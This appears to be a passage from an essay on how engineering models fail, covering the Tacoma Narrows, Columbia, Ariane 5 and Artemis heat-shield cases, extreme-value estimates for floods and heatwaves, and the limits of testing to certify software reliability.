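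The designers of the Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge, in Washington State, calculated how far a steady wind would push its deck sideways. By that calculation, the bridge could withstand winds of more than 100 miles per hour. The same theory had worked well for other large bridges of the 1930s, but those bridges were wider and heavier. The Golden Gate Bridge's main span is about 47 times as long as it is wide, while Tacoma's was 72 times as long. The Tacoma deck also had solid steel girders 8 feet deep along its edges, which blocked much of the wind that an open lattice would have let through.

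The analysis treated the wind as a constant push on a deck that stayed still. It left out the forces that arise when the deck moves. A twisting deck changes the flow of air around it, and the changed flow can push the deck further in the direction it is already turning. In simplified form, the angle of twist θ obeys

I θ″ + (c − a) θ′ + k θ = 0,

where I is the deck's resistance to being turned, k is its stiffness and c is the damping in the structure, which drains energy from the motion. The term a represents the push from the air, and it depends on the wind speed. Once a exceeds c, each swing is larger than the one before. If the net damping were minus 1 percent of the amount that would stop the deck swinging altogether, each swing would be about 6.5 percent larger than the last, and the motion would double in 11 swings. A static calculation sets the speed of twisting, θ′, to zero, so a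 has no effect on the answer. Making that calculation more accurate could not have revealed the problem.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in July 1940. On 7 November, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour, the deck began to twist back and forth roughly once every five seconds, and about an hour later the main span fell. The steady pressure of that wind is less than a fifth of the pressure at 100 miles per hour. At 42 miles per hour, the deck would have shed eddies of air about once a second. That is much too often to match the twisting, so it does not fit the common textbook explanation of resonance, in which the eddies push the deck in time with its natural swing.

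Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and aircraft designers had studied flutter, a self-feeding vibration, since the First World War. But federal investigators found that the Tacoma Narrows Bridge resisted all the static forces that designers of the time usually considered. Before construction, Theodore Condron, an engineer who reviewed the plans for a federal lender, had questioned how narrow the deck was and suggested widening it, but he had not predicted flutter.

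The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge heaved up and down from the time of its construction, and the state hired Frederick Farquharson, an engineer at the University of Washington, to study a scale model in a wind tunnel. By early November he had proposed cutting holes in the girders or fitting curved panels to smooth the flow. The bridge collapsed a few days later, before anyone could do either.

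### Columbia and the Crater formula

During the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia, in January 2003, engineers used a formula called Crater to judge damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Crater estimated how deep a piece of debris would go into a tile, and for a given tile it made the depth proportional to

L^0.45 d^0.55 ρ^0.27 (V − V*)^(2/3).

Here L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the debris, V is its speed perpendicular to the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. Engineers had fitted the formula to tests with projectiles no larger than about 3 cubic inches.

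A piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank hit Columbia's left wing. According to a NASA case study (2013), the piece was 21 to 27 inches long and 12 to 18 inches wide, and was traveling at more than 400 miles per hour when it struck. During the flight, the engineers estimated its volume at 1,200 cubic inches, which the accident board later said was 400 times the largest volume in Crater's tests. A piece of the same shape with 400 times the volume is about 7.4 times as large in every dimension, and the formula predicts a hole 7.4 times as deep at the same speed. The small tests offered no evidence that depth keeps growing in proportion to size.

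For Columbia, Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The analysts discounted this prediction, partly because Crater had overestimated the depth in the small tests, and partly because the formula ignored a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. In effect, they assumed that Crater would overestimate the depth at 1,200 cubic inches because it had done so at 3. They did tell managers that the flight was far outside the test data, but they put this on the last line of a slide whose title stressed how conservative the data were.

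The accident doesn't show whether the analysts were right about the tiles, because the fatal damage was to the front edge of the wing, which had panels of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC), a hard material quite unlike tile. Sally Ride, the former astronaut on the board, said at a briefing published by SpaceRef that Crater "was not intended to look at impact into RCC", and that the discussion during the flight had centred on tile. For the panels, the analysts relied on earlier tests with ice. Ice had broken through at impact angles above 15 degrees, and they judged that foam, which is lighter, would not break through at angles up to 21 degrees.

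Columbia broke apart over Texas on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The board concluded, in findings reproduced by Spaceflight Now, that the foam had critically damaged the wing's leading edge and that NASA's tools, including Crater, were inadequate for judging such damage. In July 2003 investigators fired foam at an RCC panel and made a hole about 16 inches across. The board's tests found RCC much more resistant to impact than its design specification required, so the panel had not been unusually weak.

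NASA had known from the start that foam was dangerous. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* (2003) describes the early designers' worry about the tiles, some of which can be marked by a lightly pressed thumbnail. The shuttle's design requirements therefore prohibited the tank from shedding foam. It shed foam anyway, flight after flight, without causing a disaster. Steven Wallace, a member of the board, told reporters that this history might have led to a "success-based optimism" (The Washington Times, 2003). That is hard to prove, but it fits what happened in January 2003. According to a passage of the board's report carried by Spaceflight Now, early e-mails about the toughness of RCC may have encouraged the view that foam hitting it was no concern. Engineers tried to get photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't pursue the requests.

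NASA engineers had also wrongly assumed that the foam peeled away, the Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Solves Why Foam Broke Off Shuttle Tank* (2004). Tests indicated that air, liquefied by the cold fuel, had almost certainly seeped into gaps in the foam or collected beneath it. The trapped air expanded as the shuttle climbed and blew the piece off.

### Ariane 5 and a premise about its path

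The European rocket Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and motion. Their software was practically the same as on its predecessor, Ariane 4. One routine aligned the measuring platform before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, so that a crew could quickly restart a countdown interrupted at the last moment. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), this feature had been useful once, in 1989. It served no purpose on Ariane 5, but the project kept it, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

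The routine calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal speed, and converted it into a 16-bit integer. Such an integer can't exceed 32,767, so a larger value would cause an error. Engineers had examined every conversion and found seven variables that might do this. To keep the computer's workload below 80 percent, they protected four and left three alone, including the horizontal bias. Their case for leaving it comes down to three steps:

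1. During the seconds when the routine runs, the horizontal bias stays below 32,767.
2. A value below 32,767 converts without an error.
3. The conversion therefore needs no protection.

On Ariane 4 the argument was sound, because that rocket could not build up enough horizontal speed in 40 seconds to reach the limit. The software had a good flight record on Ariane 4, and the supplier had tested the unit rigorously, in some respects beyond the conditions expected on Ariane 5. But nobody had tested the unit's response to Ariane 5's path, on which horizontal speed builds up five times as fast. The project partners had agreed to leave that path out of the unit's specification. The board found no evidence that anyone had used any trajectory data to justify leaving the variables unprotected.

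On 4 June 1996, about 30 seconds after the first Ariane 5 lifted off, the horizontal bias exceeded its software's limit. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit followed less than a tenth of a second later. A backup protects against a random fault in one unit, but both units ran identical software and failed for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as if it described the rocket's motion. The computer swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up.

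The fault would have been fairly easy to find. According to the board, a ground test in which engineers fed a unit artificial acceleration signals from the predicted flight while a turntable rotated it would have exposed the failure. The project had originally planned to include the units in its simulations of complete flights. In 1992 it decided to replace them with software stand-ins, partly because it considered the real units already qualified, and partly because artificial signals could not match their precision. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the decision risky. As a result, the engineers never tested the real units on Ariane 5's path. The reactor-metal experiments leave a similar gap, with high doses in one set of tests and realistic rates in another, but the rocket engineers could have closed theirs with the ground test.

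Of the four cases, this is the closest to a proof that fails because its premise about the environment is false. Steps 2 and 3 are arithmetic and logic, so a proof-checking program could have certified them. Step 1 is a claim about a rocket's path, which engineers could not establish by examining the software alone. But a formal proof would have required them to write step 1 down, and this might have saved the rocket. The board made a related recommendation that engineers identify the implicit assumptions in all flight software and check them against the restrictions on each item of equipment.

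Dalrymple and colleagues value world models partly because they make assumptions explicit, but an explicit assumption helps only if someone compares it with the new conditions. The Ariane partners had the predicted path of Ariane 5 but decided to leave it out of the document where that comparison would have been made. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) attributes the loss more to system engineering than to programming, because the project had not captured what the new rocket would require of its computers.

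### The Artemis I heat shield

NASA's Orion crew capsule returns from the Moon at about 24,000 miles per hour. Its heat shield is made of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away as it heats, carrying heat off with it. Engineers decided how thick to make the Avcoat using computer models and tests in arc jets, machines that blast a sample with extremely hot gas. *After 15 Years, 1,000 Tests, Orion's Heat Shield Ready* reports that Orion's protective materials went through more than 1,000 arc-jet tests. The Apollo capsules had also used Avcoat, and *Post-Flight Assessment of Avcoat Thermal Protection System for the Exploration Flight Test-1* reports that an Orion test capsule survived a re-entry at 9 kilometres per second (about 20,000 miles per hour) in 2014.

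That flight record came from a somewhat different shield. On Apollo and the 2014 flight, workers put the Avcoat into a honeycomb, which was slow to make and hard to reproduce (Jacobs, *NASA will fly Artemis II with the same Orion heat shield*). The honeycomb had 300,000 cells, each filled separately (David, *The Artemis 1 moon mission had a heat shield issue*). For Artemis, the manufacturer instead bonded fewer than 200 large blocks to the capsule's base.

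Artemis I flew around the Moon without a crew in late 2022. It returned by skip entry, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises out of it and then makes its final descent. Charred material broke off the heat shield in 103 places, leaving some holes more than an inch deep. Bolts between the capsule and its service module also melted and eroded unexpectedly, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024). The cabin stayed at a comfortable temperature, so astronauts would have survived.

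In December 2024 NASA announced that gas trapped inside the shield had caused the char loss. Hot Avcoat gives off gas. When the heating is intense, a porous layer of char forms quickly and lets the gas out. Between the two dips the heating eased, so the char formed more slowly, but heat already stored in the material kept producing gas. Most of the Avcoat was not permeable enough for the gas to escape, and the pressure cracked the outer layer.

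Before the flight, engineers had tested the skip entry on the ground at much higher heating rates than the capsule met. Such a test is cautious only if more heat is always worse, and here the milder heating did the damage. An engineer who compared the highest heating rates in the tests and in flight would have concluded that the shield had a comfortable margin.

It is less clear here than in the other cases that anyone could have known beforehand. The Space Review reports that Amit Kshatriya, a senior NASA official, called permeability essential and said that this became clear only when engineers examined pieces of the shield. NASA had identified some patches of permeable Avcoat before the flight, and those patches didn't crack. Engineers could therefore see the relevant property in advance, but not its importance. King and colleagues reproduce a chart of physical processes for a hypersonic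 missile that includes ablation and gas blowing out of a surface, but not pressure inside the material. The chart is an illustration for a different vehicle, but it suggests how easily a careful list of processes can omit this one.

After the flight, engineers ran 121 further tests. They reproduced the cracking in an improved arc jet, and heated a block with a permeable and a non-permeable section. This comparison is better evidence for the explanation than the damage alone, because it separates permeability from everything else that happened during re-entry. The Artemis I defects also made the mechanical wear of heat shields a recent priority for simulation, according to *A Study of TPS Defects using a One-Domain Porous Media Model* (van Gogh, Battiato and colleagues, 2025).

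### The second flight

The shield for Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts, was already in place and nearly identical to the one that cracked. According to CBS News' *As Artemis II heads back to Earth, crew stake their lives*, replacing it would have delayed the mission by 18 months or more. NASA instead shortened the distance the capsule could fly between entering the atmosphere and landing, so that the shield would spend less time in the temperature range that had caused the cracking. Specialists disagreed about whether to fly. Jacobs quotes Danny Olivas, a former astronaut who served on an independent review team, calling the shield "a deviant heat shield", although Olivas also thought NASA understood the problem and could manage it.

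The crew landed safely on 10 April 2026. Early inspections found much less lost char than on Artemis I, which NASA (2026) called consistent with the arc-jet tests done since that flight. In October, after a fuller analysis, NASA counted nine damaged spots, compared with 103 on Artemis I. The flight tested the engineers' explanation because they had predicted the effect of the shorter path, and the result roughly matched.

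The result still comes from one flight on one path. OKDiario's *Del 103 al 9* (2026) points out that NASA has not published the size of the nine spots or how much of the shield wore away. Paul Hill, the member of NASA's safety advisory panel who called the result "highly satisfying", had also led the independent review that endorsed the explanation, so his approval isn't an independent opinion. *It turns out that Orion's much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026) reports that the new path cut the distance the capsule can fly after entry from 4,800 nautical miles to 1,775, which leaves less room to avoid bad weather.

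NASA has made the Avcoat more permeable for Artemis III. That mission, planned for 2027, will stay in low Earth orbit, and a capsule returning from there has only about half as much energy per kilogram as one returning from the Moon. The new material's first lunar return is currently planned for Artemis IV in 2028, so even after Artemis III, predicting how it will perform on that return will require substantial extrapolation.

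### Which omissions testing can catch

A simulation can also fail when it includes all the right physics. The concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform sank in a Norwegian fjord in 1991 after a coarse, badly shaped grid caused engineers to underestimate the shear stress in some walls by nearly half. A more careful solution of the same kind of equations later predicted failure at a depth of 62 metres, close to the actual 65 metres. Refining the grid would have exposed this error on a computer, but no refinement would have added flutter to a static analysis or RCC to Crater. Underestimating a natural load, such as the tsunami at Fukushima, is a different problem again, because the engineers consider the right phenomenon but get its size wrong.

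None of the missing effects in the four cases was wholly unknown to science. The cracking of the Artemis shield came closest to being unknown. Any physicist would expect trapped gas to build up pressure, but apparently nobody knew that gentler heating could trap it in this material. Testing can reveal an effect that nobody has thought of, but only if the test reproduces the real conditions. The arc-jet tests concentrated on too much heat, which was the danger engineers expected, and missed the cracking caused by gentler heating. It was discovered after a full flight without a crew, which damaged the shield. Testing with gentler as well as more intense heating might have revealed the problem earlier, although the arc jet could not reproduce the real flight accurately until engineers improved it.

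The flutter at Tacoma and the overflow on Ariane 5 were known effects that the analysis omitted, for different reasons. The Ariane project already had the relevant knowledge, and a realistic test would have caught the fault, as would a much cheaper review comparing each assumption about the old rocket with the new one. At Tacoma, the knowledge belonged mostly to another profession, aircraft engineering. A wind-tunnel test with a model free to move would probably have revealed the twisting, but bridge designers had little reason to order one because their theory included no effect that such a test would measure. An aircraft engineer among the reviewers might have helped more than additional tests of the kind bridge designers already ran.

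In Columbia's case, NASA had received written warnings about foam since before the first flight. Testing helps less when the problem is how people respond to the results. In 2003, one shot at an RCC panel settled a question that engineers had debated during the flight, and NASA could have fired it years earlier. Every launch had also been a kind of test, and managers took each safe return as reassurance. Foam had come off the same part of the tank, the bipod ramp, on at least six earlier flights without serious harm. Even if each loss had carried a 39 percent chance of disaster, there would have been about a 1 in 20 chance of six in a row without one.

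These cases are weak evidence of how often an omission matters. Every model leaves things out, and most omissions are harmless, such as ignoring air resistance for a bowling ball dropped from 60 metres. The Ariane board observed that reviewers on a programme of that size successfully deal with thousands of problems. Warnings also look clearer after an accident than they were beforehand. Investigators search the files of a failed project and find doubts like Condron's about the deck, but nobody searches the files of bridges that stood, which may well contain similar doubts.

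## Events rarer than the record

Engineers can model the right phenomenon and still badly misjudge how severe it will get. A sea wall may have to hold back a storm worse than any on record, and an airliner's flight computer must fail so rarely that tests can't measure the rate. Predicting such events also means extrapolating from common events to rare ones, sometimes without a single example in the data.

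### Extreme value theory

Engineers with a century of tide-gauge readings from a harbour may want to know how high the water will get, on average, once in 10,000 years. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that addresses such questions. In its simplest method, block maxima, the engineers take the highest reading from each year and fit a probability distribution to those hundred values.

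The theorem behind this method resembles the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent values tend towards a bell curve. Huang, Stein and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating changes in temperature extremes from millennial scale climate simulations*, give the version for maxima. Take the largest of n independent values from the same distribution. If, after suitable rescaling, its own distribution settles into a fixed shape as n grows, that shape must be a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution. The probability that a year's maximum is no higher than z is then

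G(z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)).

μ sets the typical size of the maximum, σ sets its spread, and the shape parameter ξ determines how likely the rarest events are. If ξ is negative, the maximum cannot exceed μ − σ/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(z − μ)/σ)) and the chance of an extreme falls off exponentially with its size. If ξ is positive, the chance falls off much more slowly and there is no upper limit. Temperature maxima usually have a negative ξ.

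The T-year return level is the height that the annual maximum exceeds on average once in T years. Setting G(z) equal to 1 − 1/T gives

z(T) = μ + (σ/ξ)[(−ln(1 − 1/T))^(−ξ) − 1].

"Once in T years" means a 1 in T chance in any given year. Over 40 years, the water has about a one in three chance of exceeding its 100-year level at least once.

Another method, peaks over a threshold, uses every reading above some high level u. The amount y by which a reading exceeds u then approximately follows

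P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ),

with the same ξ and a spread s that depends on u. If three great storms come in one year, this method uses all of them, whereas block maxima discards two. But Huang and colleagues point out that analysts must choose the threshold and avoid counting one long event as several.

Both methods assume that the extremes come from the same process as the rest of the data, and that each year contains enough nearly independent values for the limiting formula to be accurate. Daily temperatures violate the simplest version of these conditions, because hot days tend to follow hot days and summer differs from winter. Later theorems relax the conditions, so the methods can still work. A second process that the record misses is a more serious problem. Suppose a 12-metre tsunami hits the harbour on average once in 1,000 years. A century of readings has a 90 percent chance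 of containing none, so the engineers could fit the storms perfectly and still estimate a 10,000-year level well below 12 metres.

### What a century of readings can settle

Even with only one process, the shape parameter ξ is hard to estimate. In the table, μ is 3 metres, σ is 0.5 metres, and only ξ varies.

| Shape ξ | 10-year level | 100-year level | 10,000-year level |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 4.0 m | 4.8 m | 6.0 m |
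| 0 | 4.1 m | 5.3 m | 7.6 m |
| 0.1 | 4.3 m | 5.9 m | 10.6 m |
| 0.2 | 4.4 m | 6.8 m | 16.3 m |

The four curves nearly agree on water levels reached several times in a working lifetime, but at 10,000 years the highest and lowest differ by more than 10 metres. Water would come over an 8-metre wall about once in 240 years if ξ is 0.2, once in 1,000 years if it is 0.1, and once in 22,000 years if it is zero. If ξ is −0.1, this would never happen, because that curve has an upper limit of 8 metres.

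With 100 years of annual maxima, the standard error of the best available estimate of ξ is about 0.07. An estimate of 0.05 would therefore have a 95 percent range from about −0.09 to 0.19, which covers almost the whole table. The engineers could probably distinguish the top row from the bottom one, but not neighbouring rows.

Huang and colleagues tested the method in nearly ideal conditions. They used 1,000-year runs of a climate model in equilibrium, so the climate wasn't changing and each full run gave a reliable answer to compare against. They then estimated 20-, 50- and 100-year temperatures from shorter pieces of the same runs. The estimates could be very poor when a piece was about as long as the return period or shorter. An engineer using a real gauge record has to deal with a changing climate and has no long run to check the estimate against.

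### The tsunami at Fukushima

The designers of Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power station on Japan's Pacific coast, assumed a tsunami height of 3.1 metres, the level that a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. The operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake caused a tsunami that reached about 14 to 15 metres above sea level at the station. The ground around the worst-hit reactors was 10 metres above sea level. The water knocked out most of the emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

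The 5.7 and 6.1 metre estimates came from simulating the largest known earthquakes on each stretch of the offshore trench, so they depended on the historical record just as a fitted curve would. About 400 years of records showed no great tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. In 2002 a government earthquake committee looked at the trench as a whole. It counted three such earthquakes along roughly 800 kilometres in 400 years, and judged that another could happen anywhere along it. That is about one every 530 years for any given 200-kilometre stretch. At that rate, a stretch has a nearly even chance of going 400 years without one, so the absence of one in the records off Fukushima was weak evidence of safety.

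In 2008 TEPCO's engineers simulated an earthquake of this kind off Fukushima and got a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres. Managers treated the result as hypothetical and asked for more study. The 2011 earthquake was much larger than the simulated one, so the close agreement between the simulated and actual tsunami heights was partly luck. But the simulation and an existing estimate of the earthquake's frequency were enough to cast serious doubt on the 6.1 metres.

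### The 2021 heatwave

In late June 2021 a heatwave in western North America killed hundreds of people and set a Canadian record of 49.6 °C in the village of Lytton. *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2022) averaged daily maximum temperatures over an area that includes Seattle, Portland and Vancouver. This average reached 39.7 °C, and its previous record was 34.0 °C.

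Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, fitted GEV distributions, the usual statistical model for extremes, to summer maximum temperatures from 1950 to 2020 at 438 weather stations in the north-western United States. They first treated each station separately and accounted only for the effect of greenhouse gases. At more than 38 percent of the stations, the 2021 maximum was above the fitted upper limit, so its probability under the fitted distribution was zero.

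The researchers then improved the model in stages. Adding drought, urban growth and a Pacific climate cycle reduced the share of stations above their limits to 28 percent. Requiring nearby stations to have similar parameters cut it to 10.3 percent, and accounting for how one heatwave affects many stations at once cut it to 3.4 percent. Even at those stations, the 2021 temperature was within the uncertainty range of the limit.

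This is good evidence that separate fits to short records give limits that are far too low, but weaker evidence that the better model would have been useful as a warning. Zhang and colleagues did the work after the event, and the model's drought index for 2021 is an average over June to August, which includes the heatwave. Some of the new limits at coastal stations were also so high that almost any temperature would fall below them. A temperature below the limit is possible under the model but can still be extremely unlikely.

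Estimates of how unlikely the 2021 heatwave was differ widely. Philip and colleagues estimated a frequency of about once in 1,000 years by including the 2021 data and assuming that the heatwave belonged to the same distribution as earlier ones. They doubted that assumption, because feedbacks may have made it a different kind of heatwave. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of climate-model simulations in which comparable extremes occurred about once in 100,000 years. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) offers some support for the view that the 2021 heatwave and earlier ones arose from a common process. It reports that past heatwaves shared similar ingredients, but that several of these ingredients were exceptionally strong in 2021.

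Researchers also choose a region to study because something extraordinary happened there, which creates a selection effect. If the world has 100 regions with independent weather, a 1,000-year heatwave should occur in one of them about every ten years. Part of the surprise may therefore come from looking only at the region that was hit, but a curve that gave the event zero probability is still wrong.

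Weather forecasters, by contrast, predicted the heat well several days ahead. Their models calculate how the current state of the atmosphere will develop, so they didn't need a similar heatwave in the record. A weather model that learns only from past data has less to rely on when the record contains no similar event. Such forecasts help a city to open cooling centres, but they don't help an engineer who has to choose a design temperature decades in advance.

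### Failures that nobody has observed

The harbour engineers can learn from ordinary storms, but software usually offers nothing comparable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observe that programs fail on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than because some measurable stress has grown too large. A test hour without a failure contains no small failure from which to extrapolate, and often the only evidence is the number of hours tested.

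If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance, so

e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

A thousand hours without a failure support a claim of at most 3 failures per 1,000 hours. Civil airliners are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Demonstrating that would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would take 340 years, and a single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours.

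Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach a similar conclusion for a requirement ten times stricter, a one in a billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight. They calculate that 10,000 copies of the software would take 114 years on average to produce one failure. Even the less strict requirement of one in a billion per hour isn't excessive, since Littlewood and Strigini note that it still implies about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

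Fixing the faults found during testing doesn't solve this problem. The most frequent faults appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them removes less risk. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which testers can rule out only after more hours without failure.

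These hours count only if the tests resemble real use. Ariane 4's flights were evidence about its guidance software, but they included none of the values Ariane 5 would produce. For software, as for a physical model, the record applies to the tested conditions. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

### Faster tests and redundant systems

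Some systems need far fewer tests because they act rarely. A reactor's emergency shutdown system is needed only when something else has gone wrong, so engineers can state its reliability per demand. By the same rule of three, 30,000 successful demands support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000. Butler and Finelli illustrate the difference by assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second. A program that handles ten inputs a second would then need over a million years of testing to meet their requirement, while one that handles a single input a month would need 16 days. They warn that each test of a slower system usually takes much longer, and that a flight control system can't be slowed down to reduce the testing it needs.

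Computers have become much faster since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that engineers can now simulate very extensive testing, but say that other doubts limit how reliable the software can be claimed to be. The test equipment may feed in the wrong inputs, or the program that checks the answers may share the software's mistake. Three billion simulated hours give little assurance if there is a 1 percent chance that the checker can't recognise a dangerous failure.

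Engineers can also have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote. If three versions each independently fail once in 100,000 hours, two of them will fail in the same hour about three times in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to find the same problems hard. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

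The testers might not notice a smaller departure from independence. Suppose two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an analyst who took this as proof of independence would claim a failure rate about 300 times too low. Separate versions improve reliability, but nobody can establish by how much at these levels of reliability without the long test they were meant to replace.

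### Physical limits and longer records

One reply is that physics limits how bad things can get, whatever a fitted curve implies. For instance, a tsunami can't be higher than the movement of the sea floor allows. This can be a strong argument, but the limit comes from a theory that may be wrong. Many seismologists had thought the stretch of trench off Fukushima couldn't produce a magnitude 9 earthquake.

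Analysts can also bound a probability without knowing the full distribution of the inputs. The National Research Council mentions a family of mathematical inequalities for this purpose. One of them, due to Colin McDiarmid, applies when each independent input i can change the result by at most cᵢ. The chance that the result exceeds its average by a or more is then at most

exp(−2a²/Σcᵢ²).

If 100 independent inputs can each change the water level by up to 10 centimetres, the chance of a level 3 metres above average is at most e^(−18), or about 15 in a billion, whatever the inputs' distributions. But if a single storm pushes all 100 inputs in the same direction, the level could swing by as much as 10 metres and the bound no longer applies. The council considers worst-case approaches useful if they aren't too conservative.

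A longer record is a more direct remedy. Geologists had found sand that a great tsunami left on the plains north of Fukushima in 869, along with layers from earlier tsunamis. Such deposits extend the record by thousands of years, though erosion destroys some, and the sand may stop well short of the water's furthest reach. Tree rings can similarly extend the temperature record. Zhang and colleagues cite a tree-ring study in which the summer of 2021 was the region's hottest in a millennium, although a ring reflects a growing season more than a single afternoon.

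Analysts can instead pool records from many places, as the Japanese committee did for the trench. This assumes that the places share a common hazard, and it adds less information than it seems to. The 438 weather stations have about 31,000 station-years between them, but one heatwave can set the maximum at hundreds of stations in the same week, so the pooled record is equivalent to far fewer than 31,000 independent years.

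### Simulating the rare event

Given a model of the system, engineers can search for combinations of inputs that cause disaster and estimate how likely they are. Suppose a part breaks when a load that follows a bell curve is more than six standard deviations above its average. The chance of this is about one in a billion. An analyst who draws loads at random would need roughly 100 billion runs to estimate it to within 10 percent. With importance sampling, she instead draws loads centred on the breaking point and weights each failure by its true probability density divided by its density in her sample. About 700 runs then give the same precision.

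This solves the computing problem, but the model may still be wrong. If the load's real spread is 10 percent larger than she assumed, the true probability is 25 times higher, and she could not tell from her 700 runs. A distribution's tail could easily be wrong by that much even when it is based on a century of measurements. The National Research Council adds that a model's realism may become questionable under extreme conditions. The simulation is still useful for finding dangerous combinations that nobody had considered, because an engineer can fix those without knowing their exact probability.

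### Starting from strong beliefs

Another reply is that engineers know more about a system than its test record. They may have built similar ones, kept the design simple or proved parts of it correct. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge, and Littlewood and Strigini work out how much is necessary. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, the probability of surviving a further t hours after t₀ clean hours is

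t₀/(t + t₀).

She should therefore give even odds that the program will last as long again. If her prior beliefs are instead equivalent to b failure-free hours, then after t₀ hours of testing without failure, her median time to failure becomes b + t₀. For a median of a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing, b must be 999,000. The test then raises her estimate by about 0.1%, and almost all of her confidence comes from her prior beliefs.

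A good record with earlier projects helps, but not enough to fill that gap. If all we know about a method is that it has succeeded in all n of its past uses, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is about 95 percent after twenty successes. This assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, and that somebody could tell which of the old systems met their targets.

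The most promising version of this argument is that a program may be perfect. Software doesn't develop faults with age, so a program may have none that matter, and a proof or a very simple design is direct evidence of this. Littlewood and Strigini came to think that assessors should give this possibility more weight. If a flight program has a 99 percent chance of being free of dangerous faults, the whole fleet has at most a 1 percent chance of ever suffering such a failure, compared with the 10 percent that a rate of one in a billion per hour allows. But the 99 percent needs evidence too, and a formula like the one above would require 98 perfect programs in a row.

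The limit on a credible claim therefore depends on the system. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. Littlewood and Strigini also reject a single numerical limit. A short shutdown program with no operating system and a supporting proof can support much stronger claims than an air traffic control network.

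### Certificates for small probabilities

A certificate that puts the chance of harm below some tiny number usually combines a calculation with assumptions, such as the distribution of loads or the independence of two components. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the probability that the assumptions hold, and conservatively treating every violation as a failure. If the calculation gives a probability of at most p when the assumptions hold, and they hold with probability c, then

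P(harm) ≤ p + (1 − c).

If the calculated probability p is one in a billion and the confidence c in the assumptions is 99.9 percent, the bound is about one in a thousand. Reducing p a thousandfold would leave the bound almost unchanged, but reducing the doubt about the assumptions tenfold would lower it almost tenfold. The same is true for a bridge, a reactor or a quantitative safety guarantee for an AI system.

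The inequality may be too pessimistic, because many violated assumptions do no harm. An assessor could multiply 1 − c by the chance that a violation leads to disaster, but she would need evidence about what happens outside the model, where she has the least. A very small p can still be useful for comparing two designs under the same assumptions, but it shouldn't be read as the frequency of accidents.

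Some regulators ask for less from each component. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that forbids assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, a level that testing can demonstrate. Designers then add separate protection, such as a simple mechanical system. Two layers at that level would give one failure in 100 million demands if they were independent. The argument about joint failures therefore applies here too, though independence is easier to defend for a program and a mechanical valve than for two programs. Requirements have meanwhile become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British reactor had a target of one failure in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the target for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

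Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could instead enter service under a weaker requirement, with an open decision that the risk is acceptable. Years of use would then support stronger claims. This approach suits systems whose harms people can recover from, because the evidence comes from running the system before anyone knows whether it is safe.

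## Adequacy for a purpose

In the bound P(harm) ≤ p + (1 − c), c is the probability that all of a certificate's assumptions hold. Taken literally, c is zero for almost every engineering model, because engineers know that some of the assumptions are false. An assessor who puts c at 99.9 percent presumably means that the false assumptions won't matter for the model's intended use. The philosopher Wendy Parker has worked out what such a claim involves.

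Parker (2009), in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*, argued that a climate model's match with observations confirms, at most, the hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose, not the model itself. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, explains that scientists usually know from the start that a model is false in some respects, so it makes little sense to test whether it is true. Someone who has general confidence in the model may also trust results that its simplifications have made unreliable.

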